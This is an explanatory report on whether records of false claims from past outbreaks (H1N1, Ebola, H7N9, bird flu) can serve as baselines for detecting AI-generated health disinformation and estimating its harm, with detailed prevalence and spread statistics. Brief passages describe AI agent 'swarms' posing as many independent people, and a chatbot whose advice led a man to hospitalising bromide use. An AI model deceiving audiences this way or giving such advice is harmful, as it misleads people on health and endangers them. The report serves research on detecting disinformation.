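# Past outbreak rumours as a baseline for detecting AI-generated health disinformation and estimating its harm

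## The outbreak record and what a baseline must do

When an infectious disease breaks out, false claims about its cause, cure and vaccine circulate alongside the news. Since 2009, when influenza caused the first pandemic of the social media age, researchers have collected such claims in bulk by archiving posts, polling people about their beliefs, and sending volunteers door to door to record what people said. Humans created nearly all of this material. Generative AI models, which produce text, images, audio and video on request, have since made plausible health falsehoods almost free to produce, and health authorities cannot keep up, according to Health Policy Watch's *How to Treat the Disinformation ‘Virus’ Undermining Health and Democracy*, from May 2026. The older record could serve as a baseline, meaning a measurement from earlier outbreaks against which to compare a new one. Whether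 that works depends a good deal on what earlier researchers recorded and on what exactly is being compared.

### Three outbreaks and their records

H1N1, or swine flu, was a new influenza virus that reached nearly every country in 2009 and 2010. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths by August 2010, when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the pandemic over. WHO's leading influenza expert called that number a minimum, according to *WHO Declares H1N1 Pandemic Over, Urges Continued Influenza Vigilance* (2010) from PAHO, WHO's office for the Americas. The US public health agency, CDC (2012), later published a much higher modelled estimate of 151,700 to 575,400 deaths in the first year alone.

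The most useful record from H1N1 is an archive of Twitter posts. *Pandemics in the Age of Twitter* (Chew and Eysenbach, 2010) describes Infovigil, a system that queried Twitter every few seconds for new public posts containing "H1N1", "swine flu" or "swineflu". It gathered over two million posts between May and December 2009. The researchers then used content analysis, a method in which trained readers sort a sample of posts into defined categories by hand. Their sample of 5,395 posts was drawn by taking 25 from each hour of nine Mondays, four weeks apart. Pollsters also surveyed the public about H1N1 by telephone, online and in person, but surveys take time and money to set up, which was much of the reason for monitoring Twitter instead.

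The West African Ebola epidemic infected far fewer people but killed a much larger share of them. CDC's *2014-2016 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa* traces it to a small boy in a Guinean village in December 2013 and gives a final count of 28,652 cases and 11,325 deaths, nearly all in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Four people fell ill in the United States, starting with a traveller whose infection CDC confirmed in Dallas on 30 September 2014.

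Those four cases set off a great deal of discussion in the United States, and one of the main archives from the epidemic records that discussion rather than anything in West Africa. Sell, Hosangadi and Trotochaud (2020), in *Misinformation and the US Ebola communication crisis*, started from a random 1% sample of all Twitter posts in the month after the Dallas diagnosis. They kept the English-language posts that mentioned Ebola and that at least one other user had shared, and coded 3,113 of them by hand.

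Liberia's record looks quite different. Health workers, aid groups and volunteers could text rumours, free of charge, to a central hub where staff looked for trends. The Compass for SBC's *Combating Rumors About Ebola* explains the scheme, which was called DeySay after the way Liberians introduce a rumour ("dey say"). Internews, the media organisation that ran it, has published a log for 27 March to 21 September 2015. Liberia was first declared free of Ebola in May 2015, so the log covers the end of the epidemic but not its height. Liberia also had surveys, including one by text message in November 2014, which *Use of SMS-Based Surveys in the Rapid Response to the Ebola Outbreak* (2017) describes.

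The third outbreak began during an armed conflict in North Kivu, a province in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. WHO counted 3,470 cases and 2,287 deaths between August 2018 and June 2020. About 140 armed groups were active in the area, and people had little trust in the national government. That trust fell further in December 2018, when the government cited Ebola as its reason for excluding parts of the province from voting in national elections.

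The main record here is a field log kept by more than 800 Red Cross volunteers. They visited homes in pairs, one talking about Ebola while the other wrote down whatever people said. By February 2020 they had 292,232 comments from communities with recent cases. *New Mixed Methods Approach for Monitoring Community Perceptions of Ebola* (Earle-Richardson, Erlach and colleagues, 2021) sorts these comments into themes. *Institutional trust and misinformation in the response to the 2018–19 Ebola outbreak* (Vinck, Pham and colleagues, 2019) reports a separate population survey on trust, belief and preventive behaviour.

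### Rumour, error and deception

A rumour is an unverified claim that passes from person to person, and it may turn out to be true. DiFonzo and Bordia (2007), in *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, add that rumours arise in ambiguous or threatening situations, and that people use them to make sense of those situations together. They give the example of Hiroshima, where survivors traded guesses in the week after the bomb about what had destroyed the city. One guess was a fine mist of gasoline, and another was energy from splitting small particles. The second guess was correct, but it was still a rumour because nobody who repeated it had secure evidence.

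Misinformation is a false or misleading claim, whatever the intent of the person who passes it on. Disinformation is a false or misleading claim that someone spreads in order to deceive. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* uses "misinformation" more narrowly, for falsehoods that people share without meaning harm. That distinction is reasonable but hard to apply to an archive, since a reader can check a post against the evidence but usually can't check the motive behind it. The motive can also change as a claim spreads. Claire Wardle, one of the framework's two creators, points out that one person may launch an item as disinformation and others may then share it believing it (summarised in Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe, 2019). WHO's *Infodemic* defines an infodemic as an excess of information during an outbreak, some of it false or misleading.

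The sources for the outbreak record separate rumour from misinformation in different ways. Chew and Eysenbach counted a post as misinformation if it was not a joke and if neither the public health agencies nor a panel of news outlets such as CNN and the BBC substantiated it. An unconfirmed report that later proved true would count, so their category includes some plain rumour. Sell and colleagues used a stricter standard. They counted a post as misinformation if it contradicted the best expert evidence available at the time, and kept a separate code for posts whose truth they could not determine. The Red Cross form had one box for rumours, beliefs and observations, so "We trust the rescuers, they convinced us that the disease exists" was recorded in the same box as the claim that the vaccine kills within five years.

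None of these schemes had a code for intent to deceive. The closest was Sell and colleagues' category for posts that seemed designed to provoke a fight, but someone who provokes a fight may be sincere. The record therefore probably contains some unlabelled disinformation. It certainly contains some commercial posts, such as an H1N1 post advertising liquid vitamin C. But most of it reads like rumour and honest error, which can arise without anyone planting it. People in North Kivu who said that Ebola was a business had seen the hired vehicles and hotels that came with the response. Some of those who said that the disease was a political tool had just lost their vote because of it.

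The worry about AI centres more on deliberate deception. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes sellers of unproven remedies and state-backed groups who can now flood digital spaces with targeted messages at minimal cost. It also describes "swarms", coordinated groups of AI agents that pose as many people who have independently reached the same conclusion. A deceiver with these tools can choose things that a frightened villager passing on a rumour mostly can't, including the volume of material and who appears to be speaking. The apparent speaker matters because of source credibility, the audience's trust in that speaker.

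The contrast is not total, though, because AI can also contribute to harm when nobody is trying to deceive. DeVerna and colleagues open with a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride out of his diet, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, and ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations.

### False is one thing, AI-made is another

Detecting AI-generated health disinformation involves at least two tasks: identifying false claims and identifying text written by AI. A person wrote the false post "Swine Flu Vaccine will kill you!" in the 2009 archive. If a language model produced the same sentence tomorrow, it would be just as false, and a fact-checker would need the same evidence to refute it. If a health ministry used a language model to draft a handwashing leaflet and translate it into six languages, a tool that looked for AI authorship would be right to flag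 the leaflet, but the flag would be no reason to take it down.

An old corpus can show what outbreak falsehoods assert, such as that the disease is a hoax, that someone is profiting, or that the vaccine is the real poison. It has no examples of AI-made content, so it cannot show what that content looks like. Comparing old posts with new ones does not solve this problem. Slang, post length and the users themselves have all changed since 2009, so a tool that separates 2009 posts from 2026 posts may be detecting those changes rather than AI authorship. Neither a fact-check nor an authorship test can establish intent.

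### Four uses of the record

Claim matching, which means finding new posts that repeat a claim already known to be false, is the use that depends least on knowing who or what wrote each post. It requires a list of past claims with a verdict on each, such as the list of 11 key Ebola rumours that Sell and colleagues drew up. Exact wording matters less, so even the Red Cross log might serve, although volunteers paraphrased many of its comments and translators then worked on them, sometimes twice.

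The method also depends on old claims coming back, because a matcher can't recognise a newly invented one. It must also distinguish posts that repeat a claim from posts that rebut it. In the American Ebola sample, more than half of the posts that mentioned airborne transmission denied it, while hardly any of those that mentioned a conspiracy denied it. A matcher that worked on topic alone would have flagged many people who were trying to help. Some falsehoods also depend on the facts of a particular day, which a list from an earlier outbreak can't supply. For example, one post announced an Ebola patient in a Virginia hospital when the hospital was only testing someone.

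Researchers can also use the outbreak record to test authorship detectors, tools that estimate whether a person or an AI model produced a piece of content. In 2009 and 2014 no program could write fluent, original posts on demand. Some accounts were surely automated, but spam scripts pasted together words that people had written. A detector that labels a post from those years AI-made is therefore almost certainly wrong, and the share of these posts it mislabels is its false positive rate. That rate matters a great deal when AI-made posts are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 posts in 100,000 are AI-made, and that a detector catches 90% of them and has a false positive rate of 2%. It flags 900 AI-made posts and 1,980 human ones, so about two-thirds of its flags are mistakes.

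Measuring this requires the original text, which rules out the Red Cross log. The text should also resemble what the detector will be used on. The Twitter archives consist of very short posts, and both research teams analysed only English, so a good score on them would be little evidence of how a detector would perform on a long Facebook post in Swahili. Old posts also cover only half of the test, because measuring how much AI-made content a detector misses requires samples of AI-made content, which have to come from somewhere else.

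The record might also help investigators spot abnormal volume or timing. If they knew how much talk an outbreak normally generates, and when, an excess could point to a campaign. But Chew and Eysenbach found that several peaks in H1N1 posting coincided with major news stories, and that posting tracked the number of cases. In North Kivu, comments about the response also rose during or just after a rise in infections. The baseline therefore has to be the volume expected given the news and the case count, and estimating that takes time-stamped data from quiet weeks as well as busy ones. The American Ebola sample covers a single month, chosen because attention was at its highest. It is also a 1% sample, in which a coordinated burst of 200 posts would leave about two.

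Investigators would also need comparable data from the new outbreak, but DeVerna and colleagues report that platforms have withdrawn the access that once let researchers study how content spreads. Even a clear surplus over the baseline would not by itself show that AI was involved, since paid humans or a celebrity's remark can also produce one.

The most ambitious use is to estimate harm. Several steps separate a false post from a death: someone sees the post, believes it, acts differently because of it, and falls ill or infects others as a result. An archive of posts covers only the start of that chain. It can be used to measure prevalence, the share of posts in a defined sample that are false, but it gives little information about reach, the number of people who see them. Surveys measure belief and reported behaviour, which come later, but a survey taken at a single time can't easily show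 whether one causes the other. Someone who distrusts the government may both believe that Ebola is a hoax and refuse the vaccine, without either causing the other.

The measurements are also rough. Vinck and colleagues found that 61.5% of respondents in North Kivu trusted health workers, while another survey from early in the same outbreak, *Knowledge and beliefs about Ebola virus in a conflict-affected area*, reported 83%. With a gap that wide between surveys, an effect of AI on trust would have to be very large to be detectable.

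Even a perfect estimate of the harm that human rumours did would be only a starting value. Estimating the harm from AI-generated disinformation also requires knowing how much more or less people believe a falsehood when a machine has written it in a doctor's voice, and how belief changes when the same falsehood reaches them fifty times instead of once. Those quantities have to come from experiments and present-day observation. The resulting estimate will also be hard to check, because when a chatbot's advice injures someone, the company that runs it may hold the only record of the exchange.

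## How many posts were false in the H1N1 and Ebola outbreaks

Published estimates of prevalence, the share of sampled posts that are false, range from about 2% to more than half for H1N1 and Ebola. Some of that spread reflects real differences between times and places, but much of it comes from which posts each team sampled and what it counted as false. To detect a rise due to AI, researchers first need to know how much these estimates vary for other reasons.

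### H1N1: an average of 4.5%

Chew and Eysenbach labelled 243 of their 5,395 H1N1 posts (4.5%) as possible misinformation. This count contradicts news outlets' speculation during the outbreak that falsehoods were rampant on social media. Of the posts, 52.6% passed on news or other information, and 22.5% described personal experience, such as a sister falling ill.

Of all posts, 61.8% contained a link, 23.2% linked to a mainstream or local news site, and only 1.5% linked to a government or public health agency. The agencies' statements reached Twitter mostly through headlines that quoted them. *Temporal and Location Variations, and Link Categories* (Pobiruchin, Zowalla and Wiesner, 2020) applied the same link categories to the most-shared websites in Twitter posts from the first months of COVID-19, and found news links in about one post in eight and official or scientific links in about one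 in a hundred. Direct links to health agencies may therefore be fairly consistently rare in Twitter posts about outbreaks. These link counts don't measure how many posts were false, since a post can misdescribe a sound article it links to.

The share of false posts was much less stable. Each of the nine Mondays contributed about 600 posts. Coders found 23 false posts on 11 May, 13 on both 8 June and 6 July, and 55 on 3 August. The count then fell step by step to 14 on 21 December. The daily share therefore ranged from 2.2% to 9.2%, and it rose from the lowest value to the highest in four weeks.

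Sampling error can't explain this variation. If 4.5% of posts had been false every day, a sample of 600 would contain 27 false posts on average, and the count would fall between about 17 and 37 on 95% of days. On four of the nine days, it fell outside that range. The share of false posts therefore changed by a factor of four, in a year when people wrote essentially all posts.

The coding rules also affect the 4.5% figure, mostly by lowering it. The researchers did not count jokes or confusing posts as misinformation. They also excluded retweets (posts that repeat another user's post) so that a few popular items wouldn't dominate the sample. They checked a smaller set of retweets separately and found no significant difference in the share of misinformation.

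Coders applied the misinformation label only to posts outside two categories, spam and "resources", and this less obvious rule probably matters more. The 2,840 resource posts passed on news, updates or other information that, according to the codebook, might not be factual. Coders would presumably have put a bare headline linking to a false article in this category, and so not labelled it as misinformation. Excluding the resources, the 108 spam posts and the 421 jokes leaves 2,026 posts that coders could have labelled as misinformation. The 243 they did label are 12% of those.

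The coders' consistency in using the misinformation label is also hard to judge. Two of them coded the same 125 posts, and their agreement on the group of labels that included misinformation was a respectable 0.74 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But at a prevalence of 4.5%, only five or six of those posts would be false, so the score depends mostly on how well the coders agreed about humour, worry and questions.

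The same team also searched the archive with a database query for words and phrases typical of misinformation, such as "conspiracy", "toxin" and "mind control". Its results roughly tracked the hand-coded share over the nine Mondays (a correlation of 0.82), so it may be useful for following a trend. But even on its highest day of the whole period, 20 September, the query flagged only 1.93% of posts, which is lower than the hand-coded share on any of the nine Mondays.

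Some of the query's peaks came from news stories rather than misinformation. The peak on 25 December came from a story about carbon monoxide poisoning, which can produce the same symptoms as H1N1, because the story contained words the query searched for. Another peak, on 2 August, came from a CBS report on parents' concerns about H1N1, one day before the hand-coded peak of 9.2%. The timing may be a coincidence, or the report may have prompted speculation that human coders labelled as misinformation.

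### Ebola in America: one sample, several percentages

Sell and colleagues reported that 10% of posts about Ebola, excluding jokes, were false or partly false. The partly false posts, coded as "half-true", misrepresented something real. Jokes made up 653 of the 3,113 posts they analysed, about a fifth. Including the jokes in the total, or counting only the wholly false posts, would give different but equally valid percentages.

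| Posts counted as false | Posts in the denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 134 wholly false | 3,113, all analysed posts | 4.3% |
| 262 wholly or partly false | 3,113, all analysed posts | 8.4% |
| 245 wholly or partly false | 2,460, without jokes | 10.0% |
| 245 wholly or partly false | 1,186, without jokes, truth could be judged | 20.7% |

The last row is much higher because most posts made no claim that the coders could check. Of the 2,460 posts that weren't jokes, 911 contained no factual statement, only things such as opinions and questions. Another 363 made a factual claim that the coders couldn't confirm or refute. The rest were 941 true posts and 245 false or partly false ones.

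All of these percentages are correct, but they depend on which posts are counted. About one in twelve Ebola posts in October 2014 (8.4%) contained something false when jokes and other posts without checkable claims were included. Among posts that made a checkable claim, about one in five (21%) were false or misleading. The choice could matter a good deal in tracking AI-made content. If a campaign flooded Twitter with AI-written opinions that asserted no facts, the 8.4% would fall and the 21% would stay the same, even though the conversation had changed.

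If all 363 undetermined posts were false, the false share of posts that weren't jokes would rise from 10% to 25%. That is very unlikely, but nobody knows how many of them were false. An outbreak of a new disease would presumably produce more undetermined posts, because even experts can't settle many questions in the first weeks.

The choice of denominator also affects whether Ebola or H1N1 posts appear more often false. Among all posts, 8.4% of the American Ebola posts were labelled false, nearly twice the 4.5% for H1N1. The order reverses if jokes are excluded from the Ebola posts, which gives 10%, and only the H1N1 posts eligible for the label are counted, which gives 12%. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the studies selected and counted posts differently. Sell and colleagues kept news headlines in their denominator and could mark them false, and they removed 526 off-topic posts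 about things like Halloween costumes, whereas Chew and Eysenbach kept spam in their total. The H1N1 study excluded retweets, while the Ebola study included only original posts that someone had retweeted at least once.

There is some evidence that requiring at least two retweets did not greatly change the share of false posts, either by excluding falsehoods that nobody passed on or by favouring lurid ones. Of the posts with at least two retweets, 9% contained misinformation, compared with 15 of the 229 posts with more than 100 retweets (nearly 7%). With so few false posts in the second group, the difference could easily be chance.

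### Politics, discord and denial

Excluding jokes, 36% of Ebola posts with misinformation had political content, compared with 24% of posts without it. Posts with misinformation were also more likely to seem designed to provoke a fight, which Sell and colleagues called promoting discord (45% against 26%). The differences are larger when the comparison group includes only posts that shared true information, of which 15% were political and 10% promoted discord. The wider group contains many opinions, and opinions about Ebola that month were often angry. Three-quarters of the posts with misinformation also contained something likely to make the risk seem greater, compared with 39% of posts without misinformation.

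The United States held midterm elections on 4 November 2014, five days after the sample ended, and people used Ebola to argue about immigration, food stamps, oil subsidies and global warming. The timing suggests that politics may have contributed to the falsehoods, though none of this evidence establishes it. If an approaching election draws more partisan posts into discussion of a disease, and those posts are more often false, the share of false posts could rise without any new technology. A fair baseline for an outbreak in an election season would have to come from another election season, and there are few to choose from.

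Denials, already a problem for claim matching, also distort counts of false posts. Of the 61 posts that mentioned an Ebola conspiracy by politicians, the media or drug companies, only four (7%) refuted it, so counting every mention as false would be almost right. Of the 46 that mentioned airborne transmission, 26 refuted it, so the same shortcut would more than double the true number. (Sell and colleagues give the second share as 58%, though 26 of 46 is closer to 57%.)

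No single correction factor can repair a count by topic, because people argue back against some rumours far more than others. (Why they do is a separate question. One guess is that airborne transmission has a textbook answer that a layperson can look up and repeat, and a secret plot doesn't.)

### Other samples from the same epidemic

*Social Media's Initial Reaction to Information and Misinformation on Ebola, August 2014* (Fung, Fu and colleagues, 2016) found a lower rate in posts from two months earlier, with misinformation making up about 2% of the content on both Twitter and Sina Weibo, the leading Chinese microblog platform. The study covered the 24 hours after WHO declared the epidemic an international emergency on 8 August, and the same 24 hours a week later. The researchers took a 1% sample from Twitter and all the matching posts from Weibo, then coded random subsets by hand.

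Sell and colleagues suggest that the share may have risen between August and October because Ebola had reached the United States and people were paying more attention. They also warn that the two teams sampled and coded posts differently, which may limit the comparison. The warning matters more, because changing the denominator within the October sample changes the result by more than a factor of two.

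Fung and colleagues also found that individual claims can spread or fade while the total share of misinformation stays low. Some posts in the first batch claimed that salt water protected against Ebola. A week later, the word "salt" was only about a tenth as common, while mentions of Nano Silver, another speculative treatment, were about ten times as common. Misinformation made up about 2% of posts both times, so tracking only one of these claims would have wrongly suggested a large overall rise or fall.

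At the other extreme, Oyeyemi, Gabarron and Wynn (*BMJ*, 2014) examined Twitter posts about Ebola treatment from Guinea, Liberia and Nigeria and found that most were misleading. The restriction to treatment probably explains much of this, because nobody had a proven cure for Ebola in 2014 and a post that offered one was almost certainly wrong. Location may also have contributed, but we can't separate the two effects without a sample of general Ebola posts from the same countries. Others can easily drop the restriction when they cite the result. In *Facts and Fabrications about Ebola*, for example, Kalyanam, Velupillai and colleagues (2015) describe it as a finding about most Ebola posts from those countries, without mentioning treatment.

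In their own study, Kalyanam and colleagues classified posts by hashtag, without reading them to judge whether they were true. They downloaded about 47 million posts about Ebola in October 2014, nearly the same month that Sell and colleagues studied, and sorted the thousand most common hashtags by hand. Hashtags such as #cdc and #cnn marked a post as "credible", and hashtags such as #ebolahoax, #lies and #ebolazombie marked it as "speculative". This gave about 89,000 credible posts and 20,000 speculative ones.

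Those numbers do not show that 18% of posts were false. The speculative set includes jokes and references to a television series about zombies, and a user who writes #lies may be objecting to a lie. A post with #cnn may also be nonsense. Together, the two sets make up about 0.2% of the posts collected. Kalyanam and colleagues present the method as preliminary and say the division needs further checking.

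### Samples built around a rumour

Some studies pick one false claim and collect the posts about it. In *Does Eating Chicken Feet With Pickled Peppers Cause Avian Influenza?*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2018) studied the rumour that this popular snack could cause bird flu. It spread during the 2013 outbreak of H7N9, a bird flu virus that had infected 131 people in China and killed 39 by the end of May. The snack can't carry the virus, because producers boil the feet for about 20 minutes and the virus can't survive two minutes in boiling water.

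The researchers searched Sina Weibo and another Chinese platform, Tencent Weibo, for original posts that mentioned both the snack and the disease. Of the 1,680 they found, 341 (20.3%) asserted the false link and 508 refuted it. Most of the rest asked whether the link was true or mentioned the snack in passing. The 20.3% describes how people discussed a single rumour, so it isn't comparable to the 21% from the Ebola sample. Sina Weibo alone had more than 850,000 posts about H7N9, and 341 posts would be about 0.04% of those.

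The H7N9 study is more useful for showing how the share of false posts changed over time. In the first two weeks the researchers found 387 posts on the topic, none of them misleading. People were mainly asking questions. Then 28 new cases came to light in three days, and in the third week 32.3% of posts asserted the rumour. The share fell to about 25% in the fourth week, partly because fewer people asserted the rumour and partly because more people denied it. Denials count towards the total number of posts, so they lower the measured prevalence even if every false post stays up.

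Misleading posts were also less common in provinces that had reported cases, at 13.8% of posts on the topic compared with 23.6% elsewhere. A national average would therefore depend on the mix of places in the sample. The researchers collected the posts in September, months after the outbreak, when some users may already have deleted theirs. If users deleted more false posts than true ones, all these shares would be too low.

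A newer study selected its posts even more narrowly. Al-Rawi (2026), in *Misinformation in Social Media Narratives on Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza*, started with about 350,000 Facebook and Instagram posts about H5N1 bird flu, most of them from the decade to June 2024. A script searched them for 40 terms linked to misinformation, including "plandemic" and "LuciferShot". After removing duplicates and irrelevant posts, Al-Rawi had 544 left to code. That is about 0.16% of the starting collection, but it can't be used as the prevalence of misinformation, because the search would have missed false posts that used ordinary words. Al-Rawi explicitly makes no claim about the volume of misinformation on either platform.

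Of the 544 posts, 67% alleged that someone had engineered pandemics on purpose. This figure also needs care, because many of the search terms, such as "plandemic", came from pandemic and vaccine conspiracy theories and so would tend to find posts making that claim. The study is a good source for the content of such claims, some of which would belong on a list for claim matching, but it can't be used to estimate what share of bird flu falsehoods they make up.

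### How large a rise would stand out

The most favourable case is a team that repeats the H1N1 study in a new outbreak, with the same codebook, the same kind of sample and equally careful coders. The nine daily shares had an average of 4.5% and a standard deviation, a measure of their typical distance from the average, of 2.3 percentage points. Those two numbers give a rough upper limit for one more Monday of the same kind:

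4.5 + 2.31 × 2.3 × √(1 + 1/9) ≈ 10%

The multiplier 2.31 gives 95% confidence with nine observations, and the square root allows for uncertainty in the average. So a single day would need more than double the usual share of false posts to stand out from the variation within H1N1. If all other posting stayed the same, the number of false posts would have to grow about 2.4 times to reach that share. Nine days are few for estimating such a limit, and the one high day in August affects it strongly.

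Averaging over several days makes smaller changes detectable. If the new team also coded nine Mondays, they could detect a rise to an average of about 7%, or roughly 50% more false posts. But this assumes that two outbreaks with only human authors would have had the same average, and nothing in the record supports that. An election, a frightening new symptom or a slow response from health authorities could plausibly change the average by two or three percentage points.

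A different team using its own codebook would need to find a much larger increase to show that false posts had become more common. Among samples that covered an outbreak generally and in which coders judged whether posts were true, the reported or calculable share of false posts ranges from about 2% to 21%. A new result of 15% could therefore be a sevenfold rise over one earlier figure or a fall from another. Only a share above about a fifth would exceed them all, which is between five and six times the H1N1 average. For a sample restricted to posts about cures, even a majority of false posts would have a precedent.

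Recoding old and new posts with a single codebook would remove much of this problem. Sell and colleagues published the ID numbers of the posts they used, so another team could in principle retrieve the text and recode it. But platforms now restrict access to their data, which makes this difficult. According to Al-Rawi, free academic access to X (formerly Twitter) ended in February 2023, and CrowdTangle, the Meta tool used for much of the bird flu collection, closed in August 2024.

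*Fighting suspicion and mistrust about Ebola* (Emanuel, 2026) reported in June that falsehoods on social media were a big challenge in fighting the Ebola outbreak then under way. If researchers sample posts about that outbreak and find that 12% are false, they won't be able to tell from the 2014 figures whether that is a higher share than people produce without AI.

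## How outbreak rumours spread and which ones return

A count of false posts gives the same weight to one that nobody read and one that a million people saw. To measure how far a falsehood spread on social media, researchers have to trace it from user to user, mostly through reposts. That works for public posts on a few platforms, but for much of what people heard in Congo or Liberia, the only record is what aid workers and volunteers wrote down.

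### How researchers measure spread

A cascade is an original post plus every repost that descends from it. Its size is the number of users in it, its depth is the length of the longest chain of reposts, and its maximum breadth is the largest number of users who are the same number of reposts away from the original. Structural virality is the average number of reposts separating each pair of users in the cascade.

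Suppose 100 people repost a message. If they all repost the original directly, the cascade has a depth of 1 and a structural virality of 1.98. If each person instead reposts from the one before, the depth is 100 and the structural virality is 34. Direct reposting resembles a radio broadcast. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) associates long chains with rumours.

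None of these measures shows how many people saw a post, because a cascade records only the people who posted or reposted it. Each cascade also has a single origin, so ten people who post the same claim independently start ten cascades. If AI-run accounts posted one claim 10,000 times in different wording, they could create 10,000 cascades of one post each, and a study of large cascades would miss the whole campaign.

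### Ebola rumours on Twitter

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Misinformation Propagation in the Age of Twitter*, collected posts about Ebola from late September to late October 2014 and identified the ten English-language rumours with the most posts. These included claims that Ebola patients had risen from the dead, that the US government owned a patent on the virus, and that the new iPhone was infecting people. On 1 October, the zombie rumour and the rumour that Ebola could be airborne were the most common in the United States. A week later, two others had overtaken them, one that an Ebola vaccine worked only on white people and the other that health officials might inject patients with lethal substances. The lethal-injection rumour was also the main one in African countries such as Ghana, Nigeria and Kenya.

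The team then fitted a model from epidemiology to each rumour and to three true news stories. The model sorts users into those who haven't seen the claim, those who have seen it but not yet posted about it (the "exposed"), those who have posted about it, and sceptics who have seen it and chosen not to post. Only the posts are visible, so the team estimated the sizes of the other groups by fitting the model to the number of posts over time. From the fitted model, they calculated a response ratio, which compares the flow of users into the exposed group with the flow out of it, and took a high ratio as a sign that people believed the claim.

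The true stories had ratios of 28 to 45, while eight of the ten rumours had ratios of 6.4 or less. The exceptions were the patent rumour, at 23, and the airborne rumour, at about 15.

That gap looks useful for detection, but 13 items is a small sample. The true stories were also among the biggest events of the month, including the first diagnosis in the United States, so the ratio may separate major news from minor chatter rather than truth from falsehood. Jin and colleagues also don't say whether they separated posts that repeated a rumour from posts that denied it, and in Sell and colleagues' sample most posts about airborne transmission were denials. Overall, the rumours made up a small fraction of Ebola posts and spread less widely than true news.

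In *How did Ebola information spread on twitter*, Liang, Fung and colleagues (2019) studied the spread of all Ebola posts, whether true or false. They bought nearly 37 million public posts from Twitter's official data supplier, covering March 2014 to May 2015, and reconstructed the retweet cascades of the 192,209 original posts with more than 10 retweets. About 91% of the retweets came directly from the original post, and almost half of the cascades went no further than one step from the original.

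If falsehoods spread in the same way, which the study didn't test, they would have reached many people mainly when an account with a large audience posted them. Posts from a thousand new accounts without followers would have had few readers. New accounts can probably reach more people now, because platforms recommend posts from accounts that users don't follow. Such posts make up about half of what users see in X's "For you" feed, according to *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues, 2024).

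### Whether falsehoods outrun the truth

The best-known evidence that they do comes from Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*. They took verdicts from six fact-checking websites, searched Twitter for replies that linked to those sites, and traced the posts those replies answered. This gave about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, involving some 3 million people.

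True stories rarely spread to more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades (chains of reposts) routinely spread to between 1,000 and 100,000. These are the people who posted or reposted a story, so more would have seen it. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. After adjusting for factors such as the original poster's followers and activity, users were an estimated 70% more likely to repost a falsehood. Removing automated accounts from the data didn't change the main conclusions, so the difference seems to come from human choices. Novelty may be one reason, since the false stories differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days.

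That 70% is a poor baseline for outbreak rumours because health was not one of the study's topic categories and the largest differences were in politics. The true stories were also limited to claims that someone had thought worth checking, which leaves out most routine health news. That selection may explain why Jin and colleagues found that rumours spread less widely than major news events.

Vosoughi and colleagues tested whether the fact-checkers' choice of stories had biased the result. Three students checked a second sample of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered, and the pattern was nearly identical. But the result reverses when Twitter users choose which posts to check. *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2022) estimated that posts these users judged misleading received about 37% fewer retweets than posts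 they judged not misleading. This may be partly because users tend to check posts from accounts with many followers. That is probably not the full explanation, because *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found a similar gap even after allowing for the influence of the accounts that posted them.

*The Role of Influencers and Echo Chambers* found that true and false vaccine threads on a Taiwanese forum were reposted almost equally often, an average of 2.39 times for true threads and 2.33 for false ones. How much further false claims spread than true ones therefore seems to depend on the platform, the topic and who picked the sample. An estimate of harm that used the same multiplier for false claims everywhere would be hard to defend.

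The shape of a cascade is not much help in detecting falsehoods either. False stories in the Twitter data had deeper cascades, but their cascades were also larger, and large cascades tend to be deep. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021) concluded that true and false news spread by quite similar mechanisms and differ mainly in "basic infectiousness", roughly the chance that each exposure leads to another repost.

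Estimates of depth are also partly guesswork, because Twitter's data link every retweet to the original poster and researchers have to infer who actually passed a post to whom. When DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues rebuilt the 2018 study's cascades under other assumptions, the links in cascades of about 100 users or more had an overlap below 0.2 with the originals (1 means identical). Size doesn't depend on those guesses, so the finding that false stories involved more people is more reliable than the finding that they spread deeper.

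*When GenAI Meets Fake News* (2025) used software to label images shared on Reddit as AI-made or misinformation. Cascades labelled as both had an average size of 27, compared with about 5 for those labelled only AI-made and under 3 for the rest. This difference may partly be an artefact, because the strongest predictor of spread was the number of labelled items in a cascade, and larger cascades have room for more of them. The software's labels could also be wrong.

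### What people said offline

Many rumours are already spreading by the time they appear in a public post. In October 2025, a rumour that a mysterious illness was shrinking men's genitals spread through villages in Tshopo, a province in northeastern Congo, and led to the killing of four health workers. Reuters' *Fake rumors, real killings* reports that churches promoted testimonials from people who said prayer had cured them, and that local media also passed on the story. One video testimonial got more than 300,000 views on the Facebook page of a news site with an address in France.

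The Congo manager of the Africa Infodemic Response Alliance, a WHO-led network that monitors false health information, heard about the rumour from a colleague shortly before the videos appeared. The alliance's director, Elodie Ho, told Reuters that the rumour started in communities and that social and local media then amplified it.

Ange Kasongo, who founded the Congolese fact-checking organisation Balobaki Check, says rumours in rural areas generally follow the same order, starting in conversation and then moving to social media. Her account appears in *The Playbook of Health Disinformation and the Ebola Outbreak* (Nehring and Sittig, 2026), a report for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation in Germany. The report also shows what a platform archive can miss. A researcher who had collected only its sample of about 30,000 X posts about Ebola from May 2026 would have found a fairly healthy discussion,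 dominated by factual information from health authorities and established media. Meanwhile, miners were telling Kasongo about a disease that a "ghost coffin" had brought, and conspiracy claims filled the comments under international news reports.

Field logs such as the Red Cross one from North Kivu and Liberia's DeySay can record rumours while they are still spreading by word of mouth. Neither required speakers to have an internet connection or write in English. But an entry shows only that someone said something. It usually doesn't record how many others had heard the rumour or who told whom, so researchers can't use it to reconstruct how the rumour spread. People may also be guarded when the visitor collecting rumours represents an outbreak response they distrust.

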